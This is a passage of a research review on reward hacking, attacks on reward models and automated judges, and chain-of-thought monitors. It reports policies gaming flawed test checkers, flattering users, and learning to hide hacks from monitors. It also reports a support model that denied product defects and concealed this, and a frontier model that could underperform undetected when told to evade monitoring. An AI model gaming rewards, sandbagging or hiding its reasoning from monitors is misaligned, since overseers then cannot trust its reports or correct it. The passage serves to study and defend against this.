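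Next, they searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. For the smaller Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same string raised the average for eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The search raised scores only a little on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and not at all on the Qwen model. With so few solutions, these results can't reliably rank the three models.

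Ordinary reinforcement learning still defeated the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition problems with the Qwen scores as its only reward. Within 100 training steps, the average score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This scored well because the Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the sentence contains none.

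With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. On new problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rewording the trained policy's solutions reduced it to 0.472. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the lost 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. The remaining gain may not reflect better reasoning, since hardly any solutions to the training problems were correct. The first test had suggested that style barely mattered, although it used the larger Skywork model. Optimisation may have exposed a sensitivity to style that rewording ordinary solutions didn't reveal.

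The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could initially solve almost none of these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might learn more from the same scores. The experiment shows that the scores can rise without any progress in mathematics, but not how often that would happen with a stronger policy.

### Automated judges

Developers also use general language models as judges, prompting them to grade answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reviews earlier experiments in which a short stock phrase, or even a single colon, led such judges to give high scores regardless of the answer's quality. In other experiments, swapping the order of two answers changed a judge's verdict, and meaningless text that disrupted the grading format gave trivial models high scores on automated benchmarks.

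A judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward flattery. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised a value than when they played it down. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it, so the increase doesn't apply to grading instructions in general.

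### Readable biases and unreadable inputs

Reward-model biases toward readable features, such as length and agreeableness, matter more for training than biases toward gibberish, because a policy's ordinary answers already vary in these features and training can increase them gradually. If one answer in ten already flatters the user, flattering every time requires a KL divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, whereas gibberish requires thousands. Wang and colleagues add that such surface features are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning.

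Readable biases are also harder to notice when people share them. Wen's readers accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the users who tried OpenAI's update before its release seemed to like it. A developer who reads a few outputs will recognise gibberish and can stop the training run. The empty sentence that defeated the Qwen model falls between these cases, because ordinary training reached it quickly but any reader would have noticed it.

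Unreadable inputs matter more when an outsider can submit text directly to a scoring model, such as a safety filter or a benchmark's automated judge. No KL penalty limits what that person can write, and the text may take effect before anyone reads it.

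## Trials of defences for reward models

To reduce a policy's exploitation of errors in a reward model, developers can combine several reward models, limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, train the reward model on answers that fool it, or collect new labels as the policy changes. Researchers have reported less reward hacking in trials of all four methods. Few have then searched for new errors in the repaired system, which is the kind of test that most defences against adversarial images failed.

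### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean less a penalty for disagreement,

mean − λ · variance.

Suppose five reward models score a sound answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a worse answer 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.0, because the policy has found an error in one of them. The worse answer has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, but the lower minimum, 0.5 against 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty cuts the worse answer's mean score to 0.22 and leaves the sound answer's at almost 1.0.

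The trial used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in its main runs, ensembles of five proxies with 44 million parameters each. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-*n* sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles achieved a higher final gold score than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members prevented over-optimisation, but using the mean score did not when labels were noisy.

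Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. Stopping it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

None of the three rules can remove an error that every member makes. Suppose each member's score is *r* + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *r* is the true reward, *b* is the shared error and *e*ᵢ is the member's own error. Averaging reduces only the effect of *e*ᵢ, and the variance between members depends only on *e*ᵢ. If all five reward models scored flattering answers two points too high, the mean and the lowest score for those answers would both rise by two and the variance would stay the same.

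Ensemble members are likely to share errors when they share their pretraining. In this trial, all five reward models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final scoring layer and in the order of the data. They therefore began with the same internal features and would tend to score a long or flattering answer in the same way.

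*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained network with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds beat single reward models. Some reward hacks still got past every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. Separate pretraining doesn't remove bias in the training comparisons. It also requires much more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one network, which removes the main practical advantage of ensembles.

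The 75% improvement may also overstate the benefit with human raters. People's mistakes often favour a kind of answer, such as a confident or agreeable one, and every member can learn that preference. When labels are reversed at random, the members are likely to err in different ways, because the reversals don't favour any kind of answer.

An ensemble needs less compute if its members share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three separate output layers and reached about the same gold scores as an ensemble of three full reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members that each had a small set of separately trained weights inside the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the output layer.

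### Constraints on the policy

The *χ² divergence*, an alternative to the KL divergence, averages the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, instead of the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts 1. This makes it grow much faster when a policy starts giving answers that were once very rare. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds 0.15 nats to the KL divergence but about 100,000 to the χ² divergence. The difference matters most when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

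A χ² limit also gives a guarantee if the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ on the starting policy's answers. Measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of that error by more than √χ². A policy that gains *G* on the proxy must therefore gain at least

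(*G* − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))/ρ

in true reward. With ρ = 0.8, *G* = 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. At a divergence of 4, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing.

For systems that take many actions in a row, a penalty's effect also depends on which probabilities it compares. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would choose in each situation, while an *occupancy* constraint compares how often they end up in each situation. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions, and one available action leads to a bad state that it can't leave. If the starting policy takes that action with probability 0.0001 at each step, it spends about 5% of its time in the bad state. A new policy that takes it with probability 0.003 spends about 68% of its time there, yet the two policies differ by only 0.007 nats at each decision.

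*Correlated Proxies* found this pattern in a simulation of glucose control, where policies with similar actions produced very different glucose levels. Across five environments, occupancy constraints consistently worked better than action constraints, and χ² often worked better than KL. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the two kinds of constraint are equivalent if the whole answer counts as a single action.

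No constraint helps if the behaviour the developer wants is as far from the starting policy as the hack is. Let *J* be a policy's proxy reward and *D* its divergence from a safe starting policy. The penalised score is *J* − λ*D*. If the hack has both a higher proxy reward and a larger divergence than the good policy, the good policy scores best of the three only when

(*J*_hack − *J*_good)/(*D*_hack − *D*_good) < λ < (*J*_good − *J*_safe)/*D*_good.

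For example, suppose the safe policy has *J* = 0, the good policy has *J* = 5 and *D* = 2, and the hack has *J* = 10 and *D* = 3. The penalty weight λ would have to be both above 5 and below 2.5, so no weight works. If the hack had *D* = 6 instead, any weight between 1.25 and 2.5 would work.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked for a suitable weight on the occupancy penalty in four small gridworlds, with ten training runs each. For one type of policy, a suitable weight existed in every run in one gridworld and in no run in the other three, whether the penalty used KL or a form of χ². For another type, tested with KL, one existed in 40% of runs in one gridworld, 50% in another, and none in the other two. The check covers only three trained policies per run in very simple environments, but it shows that a better measure of distance doesn't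 always separate improvement from exploitation.

### Adversarial training of reward models

Adversarial training is the main defence without a formal proof of robustness that has held up for image classifiers, and several groups have adapted it to reward models. In Adv-RM, the method from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a policy learns to write poor answers that the target reward model scores highly, and the developers then retrain the reward model on them. Adv-RM finds these answers by looking for disagreement within an ensemble, so it can miss errors that all the members share.

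*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) notes that the Adv-RM study didn't test its retrained reward models against standard attacks. The paper's own method makes small changes to the training answers and penalises the reward model if a changed answer scores higher than the original. It combines spelling errors, word replacements, inserted sentences and small shifts in the network's internal representation of the text.

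They then ran a new search against each retrained reward model. For 100 prompts, the search edited three rejected answers to try to make each outscore the better answer. It ran for up to 512 steps and could test 256 versions at each step.

| Edits allowed in the search | Success, ordinary reward model | Success, retrained reward model | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors and rearranged words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 and 276 |
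| Replacements guided by the reward model's gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 and 272 |
| Replacements with words that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 and 83 |

The averages count each failed search as 512 steps. Retraining made all three searches harder and barely changed accuracy on ordinary comparisons, which went from 63.3% to 62.9%. But the edits that kept the text most natural still worked nearly every time. Tamber and colleagues add that a smaller search budget would have made the reward models look misleadingly strong. A search counted as a success whenever the edited answer got the higher score. Some rejected answers may have changed in meaning after dozens of word replacements, so the figures may somewhat overstate the number of real errors.

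The retrained reward models also produced slightly better policies. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers of 8-billion-parameter policies to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained on the medium-strength retrained reward model won 46.3% of comparisons, the policy trained on the ordinary one won 42.6%, and the rest were ties. The policies trained on retrained reward models also stayed closer to their starting point. The judge may share some of the reward model's biases, so a small lead is weak evidence that people would prefer the answers.

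In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) searched for a reward model's errors by steering a language model as it wrote. At each step, a policy trained to give good answers proposed likely next tokens, and the search selected one that the reward model scored poorly, which should lead to a good answer with a low score. To produce bad answers with high scores, they used a policy trained on reversed preferences and selected tokens that scored well. They did this for the 5% of training pairs that they expected to have the most influence, corrected the labels on the answers that had fooled the reward model, added those answers to the training data, and retrained the reward model.

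GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 judged whether the generated answers were actually good or bad. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy when test answers contained padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. These four changes were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show whether repeating the original search on the retrained models would find new errors.

### Auditing answers during training

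Retraining corrects a reward model once, while the policy keeps changing. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, therefore add an auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability *A* that an answer is genuine. They train it against a "hacker", a policy rewarded for getting high scores while evading the auditor. The finished auditor then stays fixed while a new policy trains on the reward

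*R* · *A*^γ,

where *R* is the original score and γ sets how strict the auditor is. With γ = 2, an answer that the auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps only 4%. Those were the auditor's average ratings for 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, which the reward model itself scored almost equally.

Beigi and colleagues compared this method with several others in the same experiments. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

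| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Programs that game the tests | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
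| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use answers from the same hacker, so the difference between them suggests that the auditor adds something beyond better training data. Part of its advantage could come from extra information about the true reward, because the researchers checked the auditor's examples of genuine answers against measures of actual task quality. They also ran the rival methods themselves. For the ensemble, they used only the mean, which was the weakest of the three rules in the earlier trial.

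GPT-4 judged which programs gamed the tests, while the hidden tests gave a more objective measure. Training the policy is also a mild search for outputs that fool the auditor. In the main experiments, nobody trained a new hacker against the fixed auditor. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to withstand one because it has already faced a hacker trained to evade it. The poor record of the 2017 image detectors against attackers who knew about them is a reason to test this directly.

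The auditor also detects some new kinds of exploit better than others. When trained on either sycophancy or long answers, it detected the other fairly well, ranking a genuine answer above an exploit 75% to 77% of the time. When it was trained on either of these and tested on programs that game tests, or the reverse, the figure fell to 55% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data.

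### New labels and the helper-model argument

In March 2023, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published a general argument about defences of this kind in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use helper models to train or check it. If a helper provides the training signal, the main system earns reward by exploiting the helper's errors. Gleave expects all current helpers to have exploitable errors, because nearly every kind of machine-learning system researchers have attacked has had them. He also subjectively rates how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit its helper.

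| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which copies of an imitator solve harder problems together and a new model learns from the results | High | Low | Medium |
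| Tools that audit a trained system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Learning by imitation gives a system little incentive to fool anyone. Auditing tools provide no direct training signal, but developers recreate the incentive if they keep adjusting a system until it passes the audit.

Gleave estimated a 20% chance that robustness is solved before transformative AI (AI that changes the world economy), a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved. By "solved" he means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. He thinks transformative AI could lead to a solution by making research cheaper and robustness more valuable. In the meantime, he prefers methods that still work when the reward model or monitor has errors.

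Critics reply that RLHF already tolerates such errors. The reward model only has to be right about answers the current policy is likely to give. If the policy exploits an error, its bad answers appear among those that people label next, and the updated reward model scores them lower. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive because it needs more labels, but doesn't make the method fail.

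Some evidence suggests that a reward model can be easy to fool and still useful. Tamber and colleagues tested an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model, and searches for its errors raised nearly all rejected answers above better ones. Yet a policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter version, with a KL penalty, still beat its starting model in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2%. Ordinary training evidently exploits far fewer errors than a direct search can find. A policy trained with any normal KL penalty also could not produce the gibberish that reward models score so highly.

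The number of labels the reply requires is much less certain. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a policy avoids over-optimisation if each round of labels covers no more than the distance to the peak, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the total distance. That growth would be manageable, but in simulations by Wolf and colleagues the benefit levelled off after about three rounds. Gleave notes that a policy might also exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it.

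Over-optimised policies recovered poorly in those simulations, so developers may have to undo the training that rewarded an error as well as correct the reward model. Even temporary exploitation can also affect other behaviour. Beigi and colleagues found that when a model was trained only to game programming tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy.

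The reply depends most on people recognising bad answers. Simulations with a gold model can't test this, because they leave out human mistakes. The hurried readers in Wen's study accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before, and readers like them would reward many of those answers again. Giving raters more time or better tools may help with short answers and programs, but not with work that is too long or too specialised for them to check.

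Developers would need AI systems to help judge such work, and the policy can exploit those systems. A system that declined to score unfamiliar inputs would not need to be fully robust, because people or other methods could handle those inputs. It would still have to detect answers designed to look familiar, which the image detectors of 2017 failed to do.

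## Training experiments in which the policy is scored by a monitor

Developers can use a monitor's verdicts to find out what a model is doing. They can also include the verdicts in the reward, so that training discourages whatever the monitor flags. Training then searches for behaviour that the monitor scores well, as it does with a reward model.

Let *R*_task(*o*) be the reward for an output *o*, and let *s*(*z*) be the monitor's suspicion, from 0 to 1, after reading the chain of thought *z*. The combined reward is

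*R* = *R*_task(*o*) − α · *s*(*z*),

where α is the weight of the penalty. A policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the bad behaviour, or by keeping it and no longer being flagged. The second change also keeps whatever task reward the bad behaviour earned.

Suppose a hack always passes a flawed checker, while an honest attempt at the same hard problem passes 20% of the time.

| Strategy | Average task reward | Chance of a flag | Reward with α = 1 |
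|---|---|---|---|
| Hack that shows in the reasoning | 1.0 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Honest attempt | 0.2 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Hack that the monitor rarely notices | 1.0 | 10% | 0.90 |

The penalty makes honesty pay better than open hacking, but hidden hacking pays far more than either. If *q* is the chance that the monitor flags a hidden hack, *f* its false-positive rate and *p* the average task reward for honest work, honesty wins only when

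α(*q* − *f*) > 1 − *p*.

Here α would have to exceed 16. If the monitor flags hidden hacks no more often than honest work, no weight is large enough.

Which change a policy learns first also depends on what it already does. Suppose it starts with 60% open hacks, 39.9% honest attempts and 0.1% hidden hacks, and each strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to its current size times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At first, honest attempts gain about 15 times as many percentage points as hidden hacks. But hidden hacks grow about 27 times as fast relative to their size, so they eventually make up most of the policy's attempts. An early fall in hacking is thus weak evidence of how much the policy will hack by the end of training.

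A KL penalty favours the more common strategy. In this example, using the hidden hack every time requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, compared with 0.9 for always working honestly, so a KL weight above about 0.125 would make honesty the better choice. An earlier study by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, as described by Zhou and Tao (2026) in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, is consistent with this. The outcome depended jointly on the strength of the detector, the regularisation and the pressure from the penalty, and honest policies appeared when the KL and detector penalties were both high enough.

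### Monitor accuracy before and after training

This line of work started in 2025, when Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a policy if a monitor flagged its chain of thought. They found that visible evidence of bad behaviour can disappear faster than the behaviour.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compared training with and without such a penalty on three tasks with deliberately flawed checkers. In the first task, the policy wrote programs, and the checker rewarded those that passed two visible tests, while a hidden third test measured true success. In the second, the policy attempted hard mathematics problems, and the checker also accepted a certain kind of wrong answer. In the third, the policy translated theorems into Lean, a formal language for proofs, and the checker rewarded any translation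 that compiled. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the checker but was wrong.

Most of the policies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the monitor was another Qwen model of the same size. In the table, the first figure is the monitor's accuracy at the end of training, and the second is the share of answers that were hacks.

| Task and policy | Task reward only | Task and monitor rewards | With an added reward for informative reasoning |
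|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, Qwen | 92.5% / 95.7% | 28.5% / 72.0% | 88.9% / 11.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 31.9% / 99.1% | 6.4% / 96.9% | 94.3% / 1.3% |
| Lean, Qwen | 16.0% / 85.1% | 0.8% / 98.4% | 51.2% / 25.8% |
| Lean, Gemma | 17.1% / 83.2% | 1.9% / 97.6% | 51.4% / 18.4% |

For Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model, the paper reports that accuracy fell during training from 73.5% to 17.1% with the task reward alone, and from 68.0% to 1.9% when the reward included the monitor's score.

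The monitor's accuracy depends on how common hacks are. Only 5.6% of Gemma's answers were hacks at the start, so the starting accuracy mostly reflects harmless answers, and the monitor may have been poor at recognising this kind of hack all along. The programming task gives a clearer comparison. To reach its accuracy there, the monitor must have caught at least 92% of the hacks when the policy was trained on the task reward alone, but it can't have caught more than 40% when it was part of the reward. In the runs with the monitor in the reward, hacking declined for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 steps and then returned, much as in the example of the three strategies.

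On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor did badly even though the reward did not depend on it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a policy's reasoning can stop revealing what the policy does even when it is not trained against a monitor. Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that rewards based only on outputs can make reasoning less revealing, and that the effect can spread to tasks not used in training.

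A judge model rated the reasoning almost perfectly readable in every Qwen run. On two tasks, it rated the reasoning more complete after training against the monitor than after training on the task reward alone. People who read a sample of this reasoning and found it clear and thorough would have learned little about whether the answers were hacks.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

The paper measures informativeness by *conditional mutual information*, the average amount by which reading the reasoning *Z* reduces uncertainty about the output *O*, given the prompt *X*. Let *Y* be a property of the output, such as whether it is a hack. The best possible monitor of the reasoning can be more accurate than the best monitor that sees only the prompt by at most

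√(2 · *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

With 0.005 nats of information, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. Any gain requires information about the output as a whole, but such information doesn't guarantee a gain, because reasoning can contain a lot of information about an answer without containing any about the property of interest.

The proposed remedy adds a reward for this information. For each prompt, the policy writes *n* = 16 chains of thought, each followed by an output. An output *o* with reasoning *z* earns

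log π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log[(1/*n*) · Σₖ π(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ)],

divided by the output's length. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 chains, the difference is about 2.1 nats. If the output is equally likely after all 16, it is zero. The calculation needs no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour.

Adding this reward cut hacking sharply in every row of the table. Monitor accuracy rose, but that alone doesn't show that the monitor could detect the remaining hacks, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 88.1% on the programs and 98.7% on the mathematics. With the monitor in the reward, the final information estimate was lower on the mathematics task and for Gemma, but slightly higher in the other two cases.

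In a fourth task, solving simple equations, the rewards conflicted because the policy was rewarded for being correct while the monitor predicted failure. With the information reward, a 3-billion-parameter policy stopped misleading the monitor in one run out of five and partly misled it in three. In the remaining run, it misled the monitor almost completely but could no longer solve the task. The policy's own probabilities determine the information reward, so the policy can also earn it with reasoning that only it can interpret. Measuring the information with a different model might fix this, but Anwar and colleagues left that for later work.

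*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training can repair a policy whose reasoning has already become uninformative. Its method removes the task and monitor rewards, concentrates on the least informative reasoning, and uses a χ² divergence to limit changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought. This limit discourages the policy from giving its reasoning a new private meaning. One test started from a policy that had learned to hack programming tests while evading a monitor.

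| Policy | Hacks | Programs that pass all tests | Hacks flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with χ² limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the χ² limit, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of that drop came from less hacking, because the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining hacks. Without the limit there were even fewer hacks, but the monitor flagged a fifth of the programs that weren't hacks, and fewer programs worked.

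Another test used a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects. It had also learned, from documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown, to hide this in its reasoning. Its reward had never included a monitor. Repair reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before repair. Repair also helped after milder damage. Training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning had lowered its monitorability score on science questions, and repair recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

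Researchers deliberately induced the faults in all of these policies. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the repair works on faults that arise naturally in stronger systems, and whether it survives further training against a monitor.

### Monitors that only measure

If developers keep a monitor's verdicts out of the reward, training doesn't directly reward the policy for evading that monitor. The monitor can still become less useful, as it did on the mathematics and Lean tasks. Developers also bring back some pressure toward evasion if they use the monitor to choose between training runs, since picking the run it flags least out of 16 is a form of best-of-16 sampling.

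Zhou and Tao trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a flawed checker, and penalised it for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, which usually accompanied the hack in this setting. They tried two versions of the score used for this penalty and ran each three times with different random seeds. At the end of training, the median score was zero in all six runs, but hidden tests showed that hacks made up 16%, 88% and 94% of answers with one version, and 9%, 13% and 93% with the other. With the second version, the run with 93% hacks also had the lowest average score, so a developer choosing among those three runs by average score would have kept the one with the most hacks.

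The form of the penalty makes a low score easy to reach. For each group of eight answers to the same prompt, with mean score μ and standard deviation σ, an answer with score ψ loses

α · max((ψ − μ)/σ, 0).

If all eight answers get the same score, none is penalised, however suspicious that score is. Zhou and Tao acknowledge this, and note that it doesn't explain why the same reading accompanied such different behaviour. Three runs per version show that both outcomes occur, but are far too few to estimate how often.

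Zhou and Tao also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On saved examples it ranked a hack above a non-hack 77.5% of the time, the best result of the monitors they trained against. During training, however, the software applied the probe at a different point in the text, where its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step. It therefore could not influence training, and all three runs ended with at least 95% hacks. They conclude that developers need a separate check on behaviour, such as hidden tests. Such a check is easy for short programs but much harder for work nobody can easily verify, where monitors would be most useful.

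### Developers' rules and the decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It uses monitors to watch training instead, and said in August 2026 that this effort had focused on frontier training runs and internal use of its most advanced models. In April 2026, it released part of its monitorability test suite, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

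Companies have broken such rules by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the chain of thought during parts of several released models' training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training samples. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Anthropic's training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

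OpenAI found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The reviewer at Redwood Research said this removed about 80% of the concern the breach had caused. The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements without changing the average monitorability score. For example, if a model revealed a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader penalized the model only in those samples, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal.

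In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and stressed that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade. But the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports that monitorability declined on the standard tests. In March of that year, OpenAI had found that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning at most 15.4% of the time, and had called this good news for monitoring.

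According to the same overview, Astra is better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. If those flags depend on reading the model's reasoning, the lower count could reflect better behaviour, less revealing reasoning, or both.

OpenAI's overview does not show that pressure from a monitor caused the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly about the precedent for later models and did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

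### Applying small experiments to frontier training

Small experiments show that a policy can satisfy a monitor without behaving better, and they let researchers change one reward at a time. The rates found in these experiments don't carry over to commercial training, because the researchers made hacking likely. Anwar and colleagues gave the programming policy examples of hacks before reinforcement learning, hinted at the flaw in the mathematics checker, and kept only problems that a small model solved at most 10% of the time. Zhou and Tao used a KL weight of 0.0001 because earlier work had found that hacking and evasion were common at that setting. A developer with a stronger monitor, a better checker and easier tasks might see much less concealment.

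Scale could make the problem worse. According to Redwood Research, even the tiny affected fraction of a frontier run may involve more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. Redwood's review roughly estimates the amount for GPT-5.4 Thinking, assuming ten trillion training tokens. If the grader's access to the reasoning mattered in 1% of the 1.5% of samples it scored, the affected samples would still contain 1.5 billion tokens.

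In all but one of OpenAI's own experiments on this question, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models, and it did not noticeably change the features of reasoning that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood accepts this result for those features but expects other features to change at different speeds. It suggests repeating the experiments to test whether a model still mentions, on rare occasions, that it is inclined to misbehave.

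## Safeguard classifiers in deployed AI systems

A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still answer them if a user finds a prompt with the right wording, called a *jailbreak*. Developers therefore add classifiers as filters around their most capable models. These classifiers are also monitors, but users, rather than a training algorithm, search for their errors. Developers worry most about a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most harmful questions in a field, because someone without expertise would need many detailed answers to make a weapon.

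### How developers build and place the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system Anthropic developed for its Claude models. The system starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers of both kinds, and software translates, rewords and disguises them. The researchers add machine-written jailbreaks and ordinary harmless conversations, then fine-tune two language models as classifiers on the combined data. To cover a new kind of misuse, they edit the list and generate new data.

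The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The output classifier has to assess unfinished text because users see each word as soon as the model writes it, and the software can't take it back.

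Training a classifier to score each token is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful answer often has a harmless opening. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), weights the training error at each token in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the classifier's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens. In a harmful answer, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the classifier is penalized little for rating the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, most of the penalty falls on the highest-scoring position, where a false alarm would have stopped the answer.

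The successor evaluates each answer together with its question, because some answers look harmless out of context. It also screens all traffic with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one open model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Only exchanges that the probe flags go to a larger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement, called a *cascade*, to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images.

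### Thresholds and rare misuse

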